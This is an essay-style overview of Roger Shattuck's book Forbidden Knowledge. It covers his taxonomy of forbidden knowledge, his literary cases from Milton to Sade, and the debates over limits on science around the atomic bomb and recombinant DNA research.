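# Roger Shattuck's Forbidden Knowledge (1996) and limits on AI research

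## The book's question and its six kinds of forbidden knowledge

In *Forbidden Knowledge* (1996), Roger Shattuck asks whether there are things that people should not know. Shattuck (1923–2005), an American literary scholar, looks for an answer in myths, poems and novels, then turns to the atomic bomb, genetics, and the critics who have made a major author of the Marquis de Sade, the eighteenth-century French novelist of sexual cruelty. The phrase "forbidden knowledge" is older than his book, and sociologists also apply it to research that scientists regard as too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to carry out. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in an article also titled *Forbidden Knowledge*, count artificial intelligence and synthetic biology among the fields where people now dispute in public how far inquiry should go.

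### The author and the plan of the book

Shattuck made his name with *The Banquet Years* (1958), a history of the avant-garde artists of Paris around 1900, and his study of Marcel Proust won the National Book Award in 1975. The case for restraint thus comes from a man who had spent decades sympathetically explaining artists who broke the rules. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Temptation*, he had also recently been president of the Association of Literary Scholars and Critics, which opposed the theory-driven approach to literature then in favour in the universities. His long chapter on Sade continues that dispute.

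Shattuck's question went back to the war. In 1945 he was a combat pilot preparing for the invasion of Japan, and he and his comrades had heard that at least half of them would be killed or wounded. Then the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan surrendered. Soon afterwards he flew a B-25 bomber up the Inland Sea to see what remained of Hiroshima. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books (1997) traces the whole book to the mixture of relief and revulsion that he felt. For a long time he believed that the bomb had saved his life. It would have been hard for him to wish that the physicists had never started or, after seeing Hiroshima, to celebrate them. Fifty years later he asked more generally whether the "pursuit of curiosity" had outrun "our lagging capacity to deal with the results".

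Shattuck calls the book "an inquiry with an outcome, not a theory". He offers no general test for separating permitted knowledge from forbidden knowledge. He reads one story or case after another and judges each, in the hope that the judgements together amount to a conclusion. Readers have differed over how conclusive the book is. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books found the effort "as brave as it is inconclusive", and noted that Shattuck makes no explicit recommendation on nuclear weapons or the creation of new genes, though he does propose a kind of Hippocratic oath for scientists. David Emory Shi, a university president who reviewed the book in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why a Moral Society Should Put Limits on Unfettered Inquiry*, drew the firmer conclusion that limits are often warranted for the good of society. But in the sentence Shi quotes in support, Shattuck makes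 the much weaker claim that there are times when "we should consider" limits on science.

The book has two halves, separated by an interlude called "Taking Stock". The first moves from Prometheus, Pandora and Eden through Milton, Faust and Frankenstein to Emily Dickinson, Melville and Camus. Publishers Weekly's *Forbidden Knowledge* (1996) describes the second, in Shattuck's own term, as case histories of the Manhattan Project, DNA research and Sade. Both halves contrast liberation with limits. Shattuck thinks modern Western culture has given nearly all its attention to liberation, and that "the time has come to think as intently about limits as about liberation".

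The New York Review of Books' critic divides the book more simply, into linked essays on sexual, psychological and scientific knowledge, and finds a contradiction between the first two. Shattuck reads the vogue for Sade as a sign of growing savagery and too little feeling for other people, but in the chapter on Melville and Camus he worries that readers feel too much for murderers. The two complaints are closer than they look, since in both cases he fears that readers will stop seeing a wrong as a wrong. Still, Shattuck doesn't clearly say whether he wants people to have more sympathy for others or less.

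### Curiosity, reach and open knowledge

Shattuck takes from Christian tradition the idea that curiosity is an appetite. Augustine, in the *Confessions*, set the desire to find things out beside the desires of the flesh, and later writers called it *libido sciendi*, the lust to know. Shattuck calls it "concupiscence of the mind". The comparison treats curiosity, like hunger and sexual desire, as good when it serves some purpose and ruinous when people pursue it without one. *What Can I Know?*, an essay in The American Conservative, compares the book to a similar remark by the poet W. H. Auden, that people readily admit that an uncontrolled pursuit of food or sex is bad but find it almost impossible to believe that intellectual curiosity "is a desire like any other".

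Two writers can agree that curiosity is a lust and still disagree about whether to restrain it. Thomas Hobbes also called curiosity "a lust of the mind", but he meant it largely as praise. In *Leviathan* he says that curiosity and reason set human beings apart from other animals, and that the delight of curiosity outlasts the pleasures of the body. The comparison does shift the burden of proof, because if the wish to know is an appetite, then "I wanted to know" explains an inquiry but does not by itself justify it.

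Shattuck's second term is *portée*, the French word for the range of a gun or the reach of an arm. Montaigne and Pascal used it for what lies within an ordinary person's capacity. Pascal advises his readers to know their reach, and writes that we are something but not everything. Shattuck uses the word for the proper scale of inquiry, and he relies on both of its senses. As a description, it means how far human faculties extend, a limit that instruments keep pushing outwards. As advice, it means that people should not go further than they can responsibly manage. A telescope extends what an astronomer can see but doesn't improve his judgement. Shattuck's worry about science is this gap between human powers and judgement, which no amount of technical progress would close.

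Shattuck contrasts both ideas with what he calls open knowledge, the modern principle that people should freely seek and circulate ideas and findings. He follows its rise from the Renaissance. In Pico della Mirandola's 1486 oration on human dignity, God tells Adam that he alone among creatures has no fixed place and may choose his own. Descartes promised in 1637 that a practical philosophy could make people masters and possessors of nature. In 1784, Kant gave the Enlightenment its motto, "Dare to know". He took it from a verse letter in which Horace urges a young friend to start living sensibly and offers Ulysses, who got past the Sirens, as a model of good sense. Ulysses tied to his mast is also Shattuck's favourite image of restraint.

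Shattuck writes that by the 1990s open knowledge had become so secure that people took any reservation about it as "politically and intellectually reactionary". The Wilson Quarterly's reviewer credits him with showing that this openness is itself a dogma. Shattuck relied almost entirely on his reading and teaching, and the scientists whom Kempner and colleagues interviewed in 2002 and 2003 were less dogmatic than his account suggests. Of 41 academic researchers, 28 agreed that scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth whatever its ethical, legal, moral and social implications. Yet 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how, so at least ten agreed with both statements. The sample is small, but working scientists seem to hold both convictions and seldom have to reconcile them, rather than following a single dogma.

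### The six kinds

Shattuck sorts out what "forbidden" has meant in all these stories only in an appendix. In *Hidden and Forbidden*, a paper on concealed knowledge, the information scientists Burnett and Lloyd (2020) reproduce his six headings from page 327.

The first of the six kinds is "inaccessible, unattainable knowledge". In Dante's *Paradiso*, the traveller asks a soul in heaven to explain the workings of Providence and learns that the answer is "cut off from every creature's sight". Nobody has to enforce a limit of this sort. The soul does tell him to carry home a warning that no mortal should presume to aim so high, but the warning saves people only from wasted effort and pride.

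The next category is knowledge "prohibited by divine, religious, moral, or secular authority". The model is the fruit in Eden, and Burnett and Lloyd add the Catholic Church's *Index* of banned books, last issued in 1948. Knowledge belongs in this category if somebody has banned it, whether or not the ban was wise, so it can leave the category when the ruler or the law changes. Shattuck adds that prohibitions "sometimes stimulate human curiosity more than they dampen it" (p. 330). He calls this the Wife of Bath effect, after the Chaucer character who says that we desire what we are forbidden.

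The third heading, "dangerous, destructive, or unwelcome knowledge", covers the atomic bomb and most modern arguments about science. "Unwelcome" does not fit well with the other two adjectives. An explosive that can level a city is dangerous whatever anyone thinks of it, but unwelcome knowledge may harm nothing except a belief. In an old joke, a Victorian lady hopes that humans are not descended from apes and prays that, if they are, it will not become generally known. Grouping the two kinds together makes the case for silence about Darwin seem somewhat stronger by associating it with the case for secrecy about weapons, so a policy would have to separate them from the start.

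With "fragile, delicate knowledge", the harm, if it is one, falls mainly on the person who seeks it rather than on the public, because coming closer would mean losing the thing one wanted to know. Shattuck's chapter on abstinence gives the best illustrations. In Mme de Lafayette's novel *La Princesse de Clèves* (1678), the heroine parts from the man she loves to keep the passion alive, and Emily Dickinson writes of something that "It was the Distance— / Was Savory".

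"Knowledge double-bound" is the most original of the six, and the essayist in The American Conservative thinks it is the most interesting. A person cannot know the same thing from inside and outside at once. Shattuck's example is Camus's *The Stranger*, whose narrator, Meursault, kills an Arab on a beach near Algiers. Readers who have followed the whole novel from Meursault's point of view tend to take his side, and Shattuck quotes his own students doing so. He reads the French proverb "to understand all is to forgive all" as a warning that, with enough empathy for a person, each of their acts comes to look like fate, and no one is left to hold responsible.

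This is too strong as a claim about the mind. Courts do both every day. They hear why a battered wife killed her husband, which is the essayist's own example, and then they judge the killing. People cannot hold both views at full strength at the same moment, but they can take them in turn. Shattuck's point is sound advice about how to read a confession, but it does not establish a barrier to knowledge.

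The sixth kind is "ambiguous knowledge", which turns into its opposite. Shattuck's example is vaccination, in which the matter of a disease, given in the right form, protects against it. The Fall in Milton is similarly both a sin and the first step towards self-knowledge. If Shattuck is right about this kind, nobody can permanently classify a finding as harmful, which makes his third category, dangerous knowledge, less secure.

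The six kinds answer different questions. The first and fifth describe what minds can and cannot do. The fourth is closer to advice on how to live, although privacy law has something similar. The sixth is a caution about all the others. Only the second and third bear directly on what a government, a funder or a laboratory should permit. The second specifies only an authority and the third only a reason, and a defensible rule against a line of research needs both. Burnett and Lloyd, who want the scheme for practical use, likewise work almost entirely with these two.

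### Methods and consequences

Scholars after Shattuck have mostly used fewer categories. Kempner and colleagues reserve the term for limits on what people ought to know, which would exclude Shattuck's first kind. They find two main types in the literature. One is knowledge that people can get only by unacceptable means, as in the Nazi experiments on prisoners. The other is knowledge that gives human beings powers thought to belong to God, and so offends against a sacred order. *The production of forbidden knowledge* (2015) keeps the first type, calling it methodological, and widens the second into a "consequentialist" type that includes threats to the social order. That label is loose, because violating a sacred order is an offence whatever its consequences, and a person can object to human cloning on that ground while expecting no bad results.

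None of Shattuck's six headings is about method. This gap is surprising in a book so concerned with science, because scientists accept limits on method most readily. Of Kempner's 41 researchers, 36 said a journal editor should reject a paper whose data came from unethical methods, but 37 said an editor should not reject one whose results would undermine or clash with society's norms. The second question was about unwelcome results, not dangerous ones, and the editors of leading journals have been more willing to make an exception for danger. After *Science* published the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, a group of 17 journals stated that an editor may sometimes conclude that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs its benefits.

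The philosopher Deborah Johnson, whose 1996 paper Burnett and Lloyd summarise, explains why limits on research methods are easier to maintain. A rule against a cruel experiment forbids a way of getting knowledge, not the knowledge itself, so someone who finds out the same thing by decent means has done nothing wrong. Johnson makes a parallel argument about use, that a society may ban nuclear weapons but not the physics behind them. Shattuck agrees that scientific discoveries are not forbidden in themselves, but he denies that the people who make them have ever been able to control how they are applied. He therefore doubts that a ban on use alone will work.

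His version is harder to carry out because, as Kempner and colleagues point out, nobody can predict the consequences of a piece of knowledge before obtaining it. An ethics committee can read the plan of an experiment and object to what it would do to the subjects, but it cannot read the result in advance. The 17 journals faced the same difficulty, since an editor who rejects a paper as dangerous is acting after the discovery, when at least one laboratory already knows the result.

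## Milton, Frankenstein and Sade: what the literary cases show

In the oldest story Shattuck takes up, too, the harm comes only after the discovery. The Greek poet Hesiod, writing around 700 BC, told of the theft of fire and the release of evils as a single tale. Prometheus steals fire from the gods for human beings. In return, Zeus has the gods make a woman, Pandora, and sends her to Prometheus's brother, who takes her in although Prometheus has warned him never to accept a gift from Zeus. She lifts the lid of a great jar, and sickness and toil escape into the world. Later writers retold the theft without Pandora. She does not appear in *Prometheus Bound*, the tragedy usually credited to Aeschylus, and in Percy Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound* (1820) Prometheus has become a hero of liberation. People who know only the first half of the story see the knowledge without its consequences. In a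 passage that the First Things review *Exultant Abnegation* quotes, Shattuck protests that "we are distorting it by cutting it in two".

He is right about the later versions, but the full myth supports him less than he thinks. In Hesiod, Zeus sends the evils as punishment for the theft of fire. The fire itself doesn't cause them, and Zeus could have sent them for any other theft. Hesiod also doesn't mention that anyone told Pandora to leave the jar shut or that she was curious about it. Later storytellers added both. A reader can get a lesson about technology from the story only by replacing a god's revenge with the side effects of fire.

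### Knowledge within bounds

*Paradise Lost* (1667) suits Shattuck's purpose much better, because Milton has Adam and the angel Raphael discuss how much a person ought to know. Adam asks how and why God made the world. Raphael agrees to satisfy his desire for "knowledge within bounds" and says that knowledge, like food, is good for people who can control their appetite. Adam then asks why so vast a sky should wheel around so small an earth. Raphael says he doesn't blame him for asking. He suggests that the sun may be at the centre but declines to settle the matter, and he advises Adam to "be lowly wise", which means attending to his own life and leaving other worlds alone.

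This dramatizes Shattuck's *portée*, the idea of a proper human reach. It is advice, not a ban. The example is now a weak one, because astronomers have since answered, without harm, the question that Raphael told Adam to leave alone. Milton himself is unlikely to have wanted people to stop studying the sky, since he had visited Galileo, then a prisoner of the Inquisition, and mentions his telescope with respect in the poem.

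Shattuck finds four stages of knowledge in *Paradise Lost*: innocence, fancy, experience and wisdom. Adam names the last three in his reply to Raphael, when he admits that the mind or fancy tends to rove without end until it is "warned, or by experience taught", and that the best wisdom concerns what lies before us in daily life. Adam and Eve begin in innocence. Fancy appears in the dream that Satan whispers to Eve, in which she eats the fruit and flies above the earth. The pair gain experience by eating the fruit, and they leave Eden with wisdom after another angel has shown Adam the future of his descendants.

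In *A Preface to Paradise Lost* (1942), the Oxford scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that the Fall is simply disobedience. On his reading, the fruit has no importance in itself, and God could have tested Adam and Eve with some other command. If Lewis is right, the poem has very little to do with limits on inquiry. Shattuck rejects this view because what God forbids matters to the story. The tree is the tree of knowledge, Raphael has talked at length about temperance in knowing, and the serpent persuades Eve by promising wisdom. Just before she eats, Eve asks what God forbids "but to know" and decides that such prohibitions do not bind.

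Eve also tells the fruit that God's forbidding "commends thee more", treating the ban as evidence that the fruit must be worth having. This is the Wife of Bath effect, and Eve's version has some logic to it. People rarely guard what is worthless, so a prohibition is some evidence of value, which a clever tempter can use.

Lewis still seems right that the offence was disobedience, though Shattuck seems right that the temptation was knowledge. Milton names "disobedience" in his first line. The phrase "knowledge forbidden" comes from Satan, who overhears Adam and Eve discussing the tree and wants the command to look unreasonable. Shattuck also disagrees with the scholar Elaine Pagels and the critic Harold Bloom, who treat the story of the Fall as archaic and question whether the serpent means harm. According to the reviewer for First Things, Shattuck thinks Pagels misses "a positive force of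 evil in history and in ourselves". He takes sin literally enough to believe that good intentions are a poor safeguard.

In *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton attacked Parliament's order that officials must license every book before it was printed. He argued that since the Fall we know good only through evil, and that he could not praise a virtue that had never faced its adversary. The critic in The New York Review of Books wonders whether the man who wrote this could also believe, as Raphael's speech suggests, that some things are too dangerous to seek. The two works are fairly consistent if we consider who sets the limit. In the pamphlet Milton objects to an official who decides in advance what everyone may read, while Raphael is advising one man about his own appetite. Even in *Areopagitica*, Milton says that God commands temperance while giving us "minds that can wander beyond all limit and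 satiety". He was also willing to let the authorities punish a harmful book after publication, and he did not extend his toleration to Catholicism.

A harder problem for Shattuck's reading comes from his own description of *Paradise Lost* as "a tale about the downward path to wisdom", since that path runs through sin. If Adam and Eve become wise only by eating the fruit, their story is difficult to use as an argument for obeying the prohibition. Adam notices this himself near the end, when he hears how much good will come of his crime and doesn't know whether to repent or rejoice.

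Milton gives other answers that would serve Shattuck better. God says that Adam would have been happier knowing only good and no evil. Raphael suggests that human beings, if they stay obedient, may in time become something like angels. Adam's phrase is "warned, *or* by experience taught", so a warning might have been enough. Shattuck relies mainly on learning through experience, the answer that most weakens his argument. Learning from a mistake is a reasonable way to become wise when the person who makes it survives and can put some of it right, but it is not a workable policy for mistakes that cannot be undone.

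### Two overreachers and their admirers

Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* (1818) "The Modern Prometheus". Victor Frankenstein, a student of science, makes a living creature out of dead matter, finds it hideous and runs away. The creature, whom everyone rejects, kills Victor's young brother, his closest friend and his bride, and Victor dies in the Arctic while hunting it. Goethe's Faust, a scholar sick of learning, bets the devil that he will never find a moment he wants to last. He seduces a young woman, Gretchen, who drowns their child and dies in prison. In the second part (1832), an old couple die when the devil's men clear their cottage to make way for Faust's project to reclaim land from the sea. Yet angels carry Faust up to heaven, singing that they can redeem anyone who never stops striving.

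The devil takes Faust in the German chapbook of 1587 and in Christopher Marlowe's play, but Goethe's Faust is saved, so Faust, like Prometheus, became nobler over the centuries. Shattuck thinks modern people have adopted Goethe's ending as their own. They believe, he writes, that "our thirst for knowledge and experience is protected in high places".

In a passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints, Shattuck says that most of us pursue wealth, power, fame or sex without breaking any great prohibition, while a few people can accept no limit whatever. The Athenians called the greed of such people *pleonexia*. Shattuck is less troubled by these people than by everyone else's admiration for them. He quotes the historian Jacob Burckhardt, who wrote that a tyrant of Renaissance Milan "almost disarms our moral judgment" because he governed so brilliantly. Shattuck concludes that Faust and Frankenstein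 "cannot be our heroes". When he asks whether they must then be monsters, he replies only that we should be able to recognise that side of them.

The same passage contains about the closest thing to a proposal in the literary chapters. Shattuck contrasts the overreachers with a line of humble heroes, from Socrates and Buddha to Martin Luther King, but concedes that their example has done little to restrain human aggression. He places more hope in the people who built the institutions of law and democracy, which may allow "a new form of greatness in freedom within bounds". The reviewer for First Things admired the book but complained that it gives little practical advice. Shattuck doesn't say which institutions he means or how they would restrain a scientist like Frankenstein.

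It is also doubtful that knowledge ruins anyone in *Faust* or *Frankenstein*. Gretchen suffers because Faust seduces her, and the old couple because he has them evicted. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in his essay *Love Your Monsters* (2012) that Victor's crime was abandoning his creature, not making it. Shattuck himself blames Faust and Victor for "yielding to desire without fully consulting the soul's scruples", which is a fault in how they acted on what they knew.

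Other episodes in the novel better support the idea of forbidden knowledge. Victor agrees to make the creature a mate, then tears her apart half finished because he fears that the two might breed a race dangerous to humanity. Later he refuses to tell Walton, the explorer who rescues him from the ice, how he gave the creature life. So Mary Shelley does show a researcher abandon his work because of harm he predicts, and keep a true finding secret for good. But Victor is not consistent, since he also urges Walton's frightened crew to sail on towards the Pole, and Walton turns back because the crew insist.

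In his chapter on abstinence, Shattuck takes his counterexamples from Mme de Lafayette and Emily Dickinson. Lafayette's princess refuses the man she loves, even after her husband's death frees her to marry him. Shattuck says both writers accept that "to acknowledge a limit on experience may extend our freedom to be ourselves". He could not easily name a work in which a man does the renouncing, and the reviewer for First Things suggested Cyrano de Bergerac, Dickens's Sydney Carton and Quasimodo. The chapter makes restraint look attractive, which few arguments for limits do. But the princess decides only for herself and the duke she refuses, so her example doesn't show when to impose a limit on other people.

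### Sade: neither burned nor a classic

The Marquis de Sade (1740–1814) is Shattuck's extreme case and the subject of his longest chapter, about seventy pages. French authorities arrested Sade in 1777 for offences that included whipping and wounding prostitutes, and he wrote much of his fiction in prison. His books circulated in secret for more than a century. In 1957 a Paris court convicted the publisher Jean-Jacques Pauvert for printing them, and in 1990 Gallimard began to issue them in the Pléiade, its library of classics. In *Reflections on Sade*, written for Partisan Review, H. J. Kaplan (2000) describes how an author barely mentionable in polite society became the subject of a huge body of commentary. He notes that even disapproval could help Sade's reputation. Albert Camus took a dim view of Sade's "absolute negation", but gave him "a sort of consecration" by treating him as the first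 great rebel.

Simone de Beauvoir asked in 1951 whether we must burn Sade. Shattuck answers no, and compares Sade's books to the deadly strains of disease that laboratories keep for research. He thinks a more relevant question is whether we should rehabilitate Sade and read him as a major writer alongside Machiavelli, Rousseau and George Eliot. He again answers no, and to defend that answer he has to address four claims that Sade's admirers make.

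One claim is that Sade discovered a new kind of sublime. The French writer Georges Bataille compared his scenes of cruelty to storms and precipices, which are both terrible and elevating. Shattuck replies that what Sade recommends is "the systematic elimination of all feeling for other people". The comparison also fails for the simpler reason that cruelty, unlike a storm, is something a person does.

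Others rank Sade as a thinker. The American critic Camille Paglia called him "a great writer and philosopher" and blamed timidity for his absence from university courses. Shattuck answers largely by quoting Sade. He says that admirers discuss crime, nature and freedom in decorous terms and leave out the acts Sade describes, so he prints a long extract from the novel *Juliette* (1797), with a warning to parents and teachers at the front of his own book. Readers can then judge whether the philosophy is still convincing beside the scenes that illustrate it. The tactic is fair, but it doesn't answer a more modest argument from the German philosophers Adorno and Horkheimer, which Pistelli (2020) recalls in *Commonplace Book*. They thought Sade exposed the hidden underside of the Enlightenment, and he could be important evidence about his age in this way without being a great writer.

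Paglia also supplied the third defence, that Sade's books contain "ideas not acts". Shattuck objects that this makes art something that "entails no responsibilities". He argues similarly about science, where he doubts that anyone can keep pure research apart from its uses.

Finally, some of Sade's admirers hold that people must confront evil to understand it or become immune to it. In his next book, *Candor and Perversion* (reviewed in The Christian Science Monitor's *The culture wars aren't over yet*), Shattuck complained that we behave as though we had no fear of vice and could use it "to inoculate" ourselves. This complaint is hard to reconcile with his own use of vaccination as an example of ambiguous knowledge. He would have to show that Sade is the wrong dose or the wrong preparation, and literary criticism has no obvious way to measure either.

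Shattuck would keep Sade's books from children and label them honestly for everyone else. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, he writes that Sade is "forbidden knowledge that we may not forbid", and that the label should call him "potential poison". His laboratory comparison would justify much stricter limits, since laboratories do not sell their strains to the public. The Wife of Bath effect is another difficulty. In experiments that the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published in 1996, warning labels increased people's interest in violent programmes, while labels that only described the content did not. A publisher who took Shattuck's advice would do better to describe the book's contents and leave out the word "poison".

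### Did Sade make murderers?

"Poison" is also a claim about cause and effect. Shattuck discusses Ted Bundy, who murdered dozens of young women in the United States in the 1970s, and the Moors murderers, Ian Brady and Myra Hindley, who killed five children and teenagers in the north of England between 1963 and 1965. He concludes that Sade's "moral nihilism has entered our cultural bloodstream", among criminals as well as intellectuals.

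The Brady and Bundy cases are weak evidence that violent material leads people to murder. Brady had read Sade before the murders, but a man already drawn to cruelty would be likely to look for such books. Bundy blamed violent pornography in an interview the day before his execution in 1989, when he had reason to blame something other than himself. Both cases were also chosen because they ended in murder, which leaves out the readers who harmed nobody.

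Research on larger groups gives Shattuck only limited support. In *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2022), Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley pooled experiments, surveys and population studies going back to the 1970s. They found no link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and a weak correlation for violent pornography. They could not tell whether the material makes people aggressive or aggressive people choose it. In the population studies, sexual aggression tended to be lower where pornography was more available. However, an earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies from seven countries, by Paul Wright and colleagues (2016), found that people who used more pornography were more likely to have committed acts of sexual aggression, perhaps more so when the content was violent.

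None of this research is about murder or about long eighteenth-century novels full of speeches. It is consistent with Shattuck's suspicion that violent material makes some people worse, but it can't show that Sade's books turned Bundy or Brady into murderers. Shattuck's case against treating Sade as a classic doesn't depend on that claim, because a critic can think a book vicious and overrated even if it has never led to a crime.

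### How critics took these chapters

Reviewers mostly liked the chapter on Sade. Kirkus Reviews (1996) called it "wonderfully impassioned". The reviewer for First Things found Shattuck's treatment of the arguments for studying Sade devastating, and even regretted that the French authorities had not destroyed the manuscripts at the time. Pistelli found the chapter "disappointing", though he grants that Shattuck effectively rebuts Sade's French modernist admirers.

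The most searching criticism of Shattuck is still the charge, made in The New York Review of Books, that he fears both too little sympathy for others and too much. In Melville's *Billy Budd*, a young sailor whose stammer keeps him from answering a false accusation strikes his accuser dead, and Shattuck's students were inclined to pardon him. Shattuck tries to settle the matter with Coleridge's definition of a sin as originating in the agent and not in "the compulsion of circumstances". The critic points out that the answer then depends on whether a stammer counts as a circumstance. Shattuck offers no rule for deciding that, so he cannot say how much sympathy is too much.

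Sade kept his defenders, though they grew more cautious. In *Books*, a review of two new biographies, Arditti (1999) granted him a "conditional" reprieve. One of the biographers, Francine du Plessix Gray, regarded him as the "father of modernism". Hewat's review, *At Home with the Marquis de Sade*, covered her book alongside a hostile study by Laurence Bongie, who attacked Sade as a monotonous pornographer and a false prophet of free speech. A later article in The New York Review of Books described his reputation as "tottering badly" after the biographies. Thus, without any label on the books, open discussion had done some of what Shattuck wanted. The French state, however, declared the manuscript of *The 120 Days of Sodom* a national treasure in 2017 and acquired it for the national library in 2021 at a price of 4.55 million euros.

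Kirkus Reviews found Shattuck "less persuasive" when he moved from literature to the dilemmas of working scientists. A novelist decides how an experiment turns out. Victor's creature kills because Mary Shelley chose to make it kill, so a biologist or physicist cannot use the novel to judge how likely a real experiment is to end in disaster.

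## The atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and the human genome

Shattuck turns to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs, for evidence from real research. He focuses on J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. In pages that Mars Hill Audio reprints, Shattuck calls Oppenheimer "a chastened Frankenstein" and says we have made him answer for two separate decisions, to manufacture the bomb and to use it.

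### Oppenheimer and the "phantom" frontier

In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer told his colleagues at Los Alamos that they had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity". He said scientists cannot stop such a thing because they believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it. But two years later, in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that "the physicists have known sin".

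Shattuck points out that the remark is odd in a lecture that mostly defends science. Oppenheimer describes two views of why science is valuable, one based on its effects on people's lives and the other on the truthful way of life of those who practise it. He thinks both are partly right, but says that working scientists feel closer to the second and are "ineffective" when they try to take responsibility for the results, which is a job for statesmen. The paragraph about sin follows. Shattuck thinks Oppenheimer was close to proposing a Hippocratic oath for scientists. That seems generous, since Oppenheimer plainly felt guilty but had no proposal, and had just told physicists to leave the consequences to politicians.

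Shattuck himself argues that nobody can separate pure research, which finds out how things work, from applied research, which puts the findings to use. He calls the frontier between them "a phantom that appears on many maps" but is hard to locate on the ground. If he is right, scientists cannot disclaim responsibility for how their findings are used.

In a 1978 essay for *Daedalus*, the biologist David Baltimore argued that society may direct technology towards its needs but should not choose which basic questions scientists pursue, because nobody can tell where basic research will lead. He conceded that his arguments weaken as research becomes more applied. Many of the academics whom Kempner and colleagues interviewed made the same distinction. One microbiologist said that knowledge is just knowledge, "but what you do with it is something else". Shattuck replies that discoverers have never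 controlled the uses of their findings. Baltimore's premise also supports Shattuck's case more than Baltimore's own, because nobody can promise that the results of basic research will be harmless without knowing where it will lead.

The discovery of nuclear fission partly supports Shattuck. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin who were not looking for a weapon, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons had produced barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks physicists elsewhere saw that a chain reaction might be possible, and Leo Szilard, who later prompted Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb, asked his colleagues to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. So fission stayed "pure" for only a few months. But the bomb took another six years and more than 100,000 workers, and somebody decided to continue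 at each stage.

Shattuck looks for points at which the Americans might have stopped. According to the reviewer for The New York Review of Books, he asks whether they could have threatened to use the bomb, demonstrated it over a barren island or dropped it away from a city. In June 1945 some of the project's scientists argued against using it without warning, and Oppenheimer rejected their report. These alternatives all concern the use of a finished bomb, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat stopped before it was built. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. Shattuck writes that only the fear of an enemy getting the bomb first had justified the effort. Yet nearly everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, which is better evidence for Shattuck's view of scientific momentum than Oppenheimer's remarks about sin.

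### Who would tie the ropes?

To counter momentum, Shattuck offers the example of Odysseus. In Homer, the Sirens lure sailors to their deaths with a song that offers knowledge, claiming to know everything that happens on earth. Odysseus stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he signals to them to let him go, and they tie him tighter. The reviewer for The Wilson Quarterly takes this as a lesson in approaching dangerous knowledge with "prudence and precaution".

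The arrangement works because Odysseus was warned, gives the order while still calm, and has a crew who cannot hear what tempts him. Scientists rarely have all of these advantages. Shattuck asks, "Who, if anyone," could or should bind scientists to a mast, but doesn't answer. Scientists who bind themselves can also untie themselves. Many of Kempner's interviewees nonetheless wanted scientists, not politicians, to decide which research is too dangerous, and one regretted that "people who don't understand the science" were making such decisions. The reviewer for First Things agrees with Shattuck that in the end only government can set binding rules, but doesn't trust the courts to do it well. Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939 shows that a scientist who restrains himself cannot make a rival elsewhere do the same.

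Shattuck distinguishes five grounds for limiting research (practical, prudential, legal, moral and mixed) and gives a case for each. His practical case is Archimedes, who designed machines that held off a Roman siege of Syracuse. Plutarch, in a passage that the Harvard Mathematics Department reproduces, says that Archimedes regarded the machines as "mere amusements in geometry" and took up such work at King Hiero's request. Plutarch also says that Archimedes refused to write a treatise on engineering because he thought the subject vulgar. His restraint was a matter of taste, and his machines still wrecked Roman ships.

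The legal case is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman it had classed as "feeble-minded". For the moral ground, Shattuck cites Lebensborn, the SS programme that ran maternity homes for mothers it considered racially valuable and later took part in kidnapping children from occupied countries. Both cases make it hard to trust the state to enforce limits on knowledge, since in *Buck* the highest court removed a limit instead of imposing one. They are weaker as arguments against knowledge itself, because kidnapping can be condemned without a theory of forbidden knowledge and the theory behind Buck's sterilisation was largely false. Historians have found no good evidence that she was feeble-minded. Better genetics helped to discredit eugenics, so these cases give open knowledge some support.

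### Recombinant DNA

Shattuck's prudential case is much more useful, because biologists in the 1970s tried to set limits on their own research in advance. Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco developed a practical method for making it in 1973. Paul Berg, a biochemist also at Stanford, had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

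In July 1974 eleven biologists, including Berg, Baltimore, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but laboratories generally complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, with four levels of containment from minimal to high. For riskier work they also wanted weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they advised against a few experiments. The First Things review repeats Shattuck's story of a conference where gene researchers showed no qualms until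 a lawyer explained their legal liability, and the room fell silent. Lawyers did give such a warning at Asilomar. If that is the meeting Shattuck means, the story is unfair, because biologists had already paused the work for seven months without any lawyer telling them to.

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar agreement into guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976. That summer Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the second-highest level of containment, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents who were not experts in the field to study them. In January 1977 the board recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Of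 everyone in the story, the council and its board came closest to the role of Odysseus's crew, who kept him tied to the mast while he listened to the Sirens, and the arrangement worked rather well.

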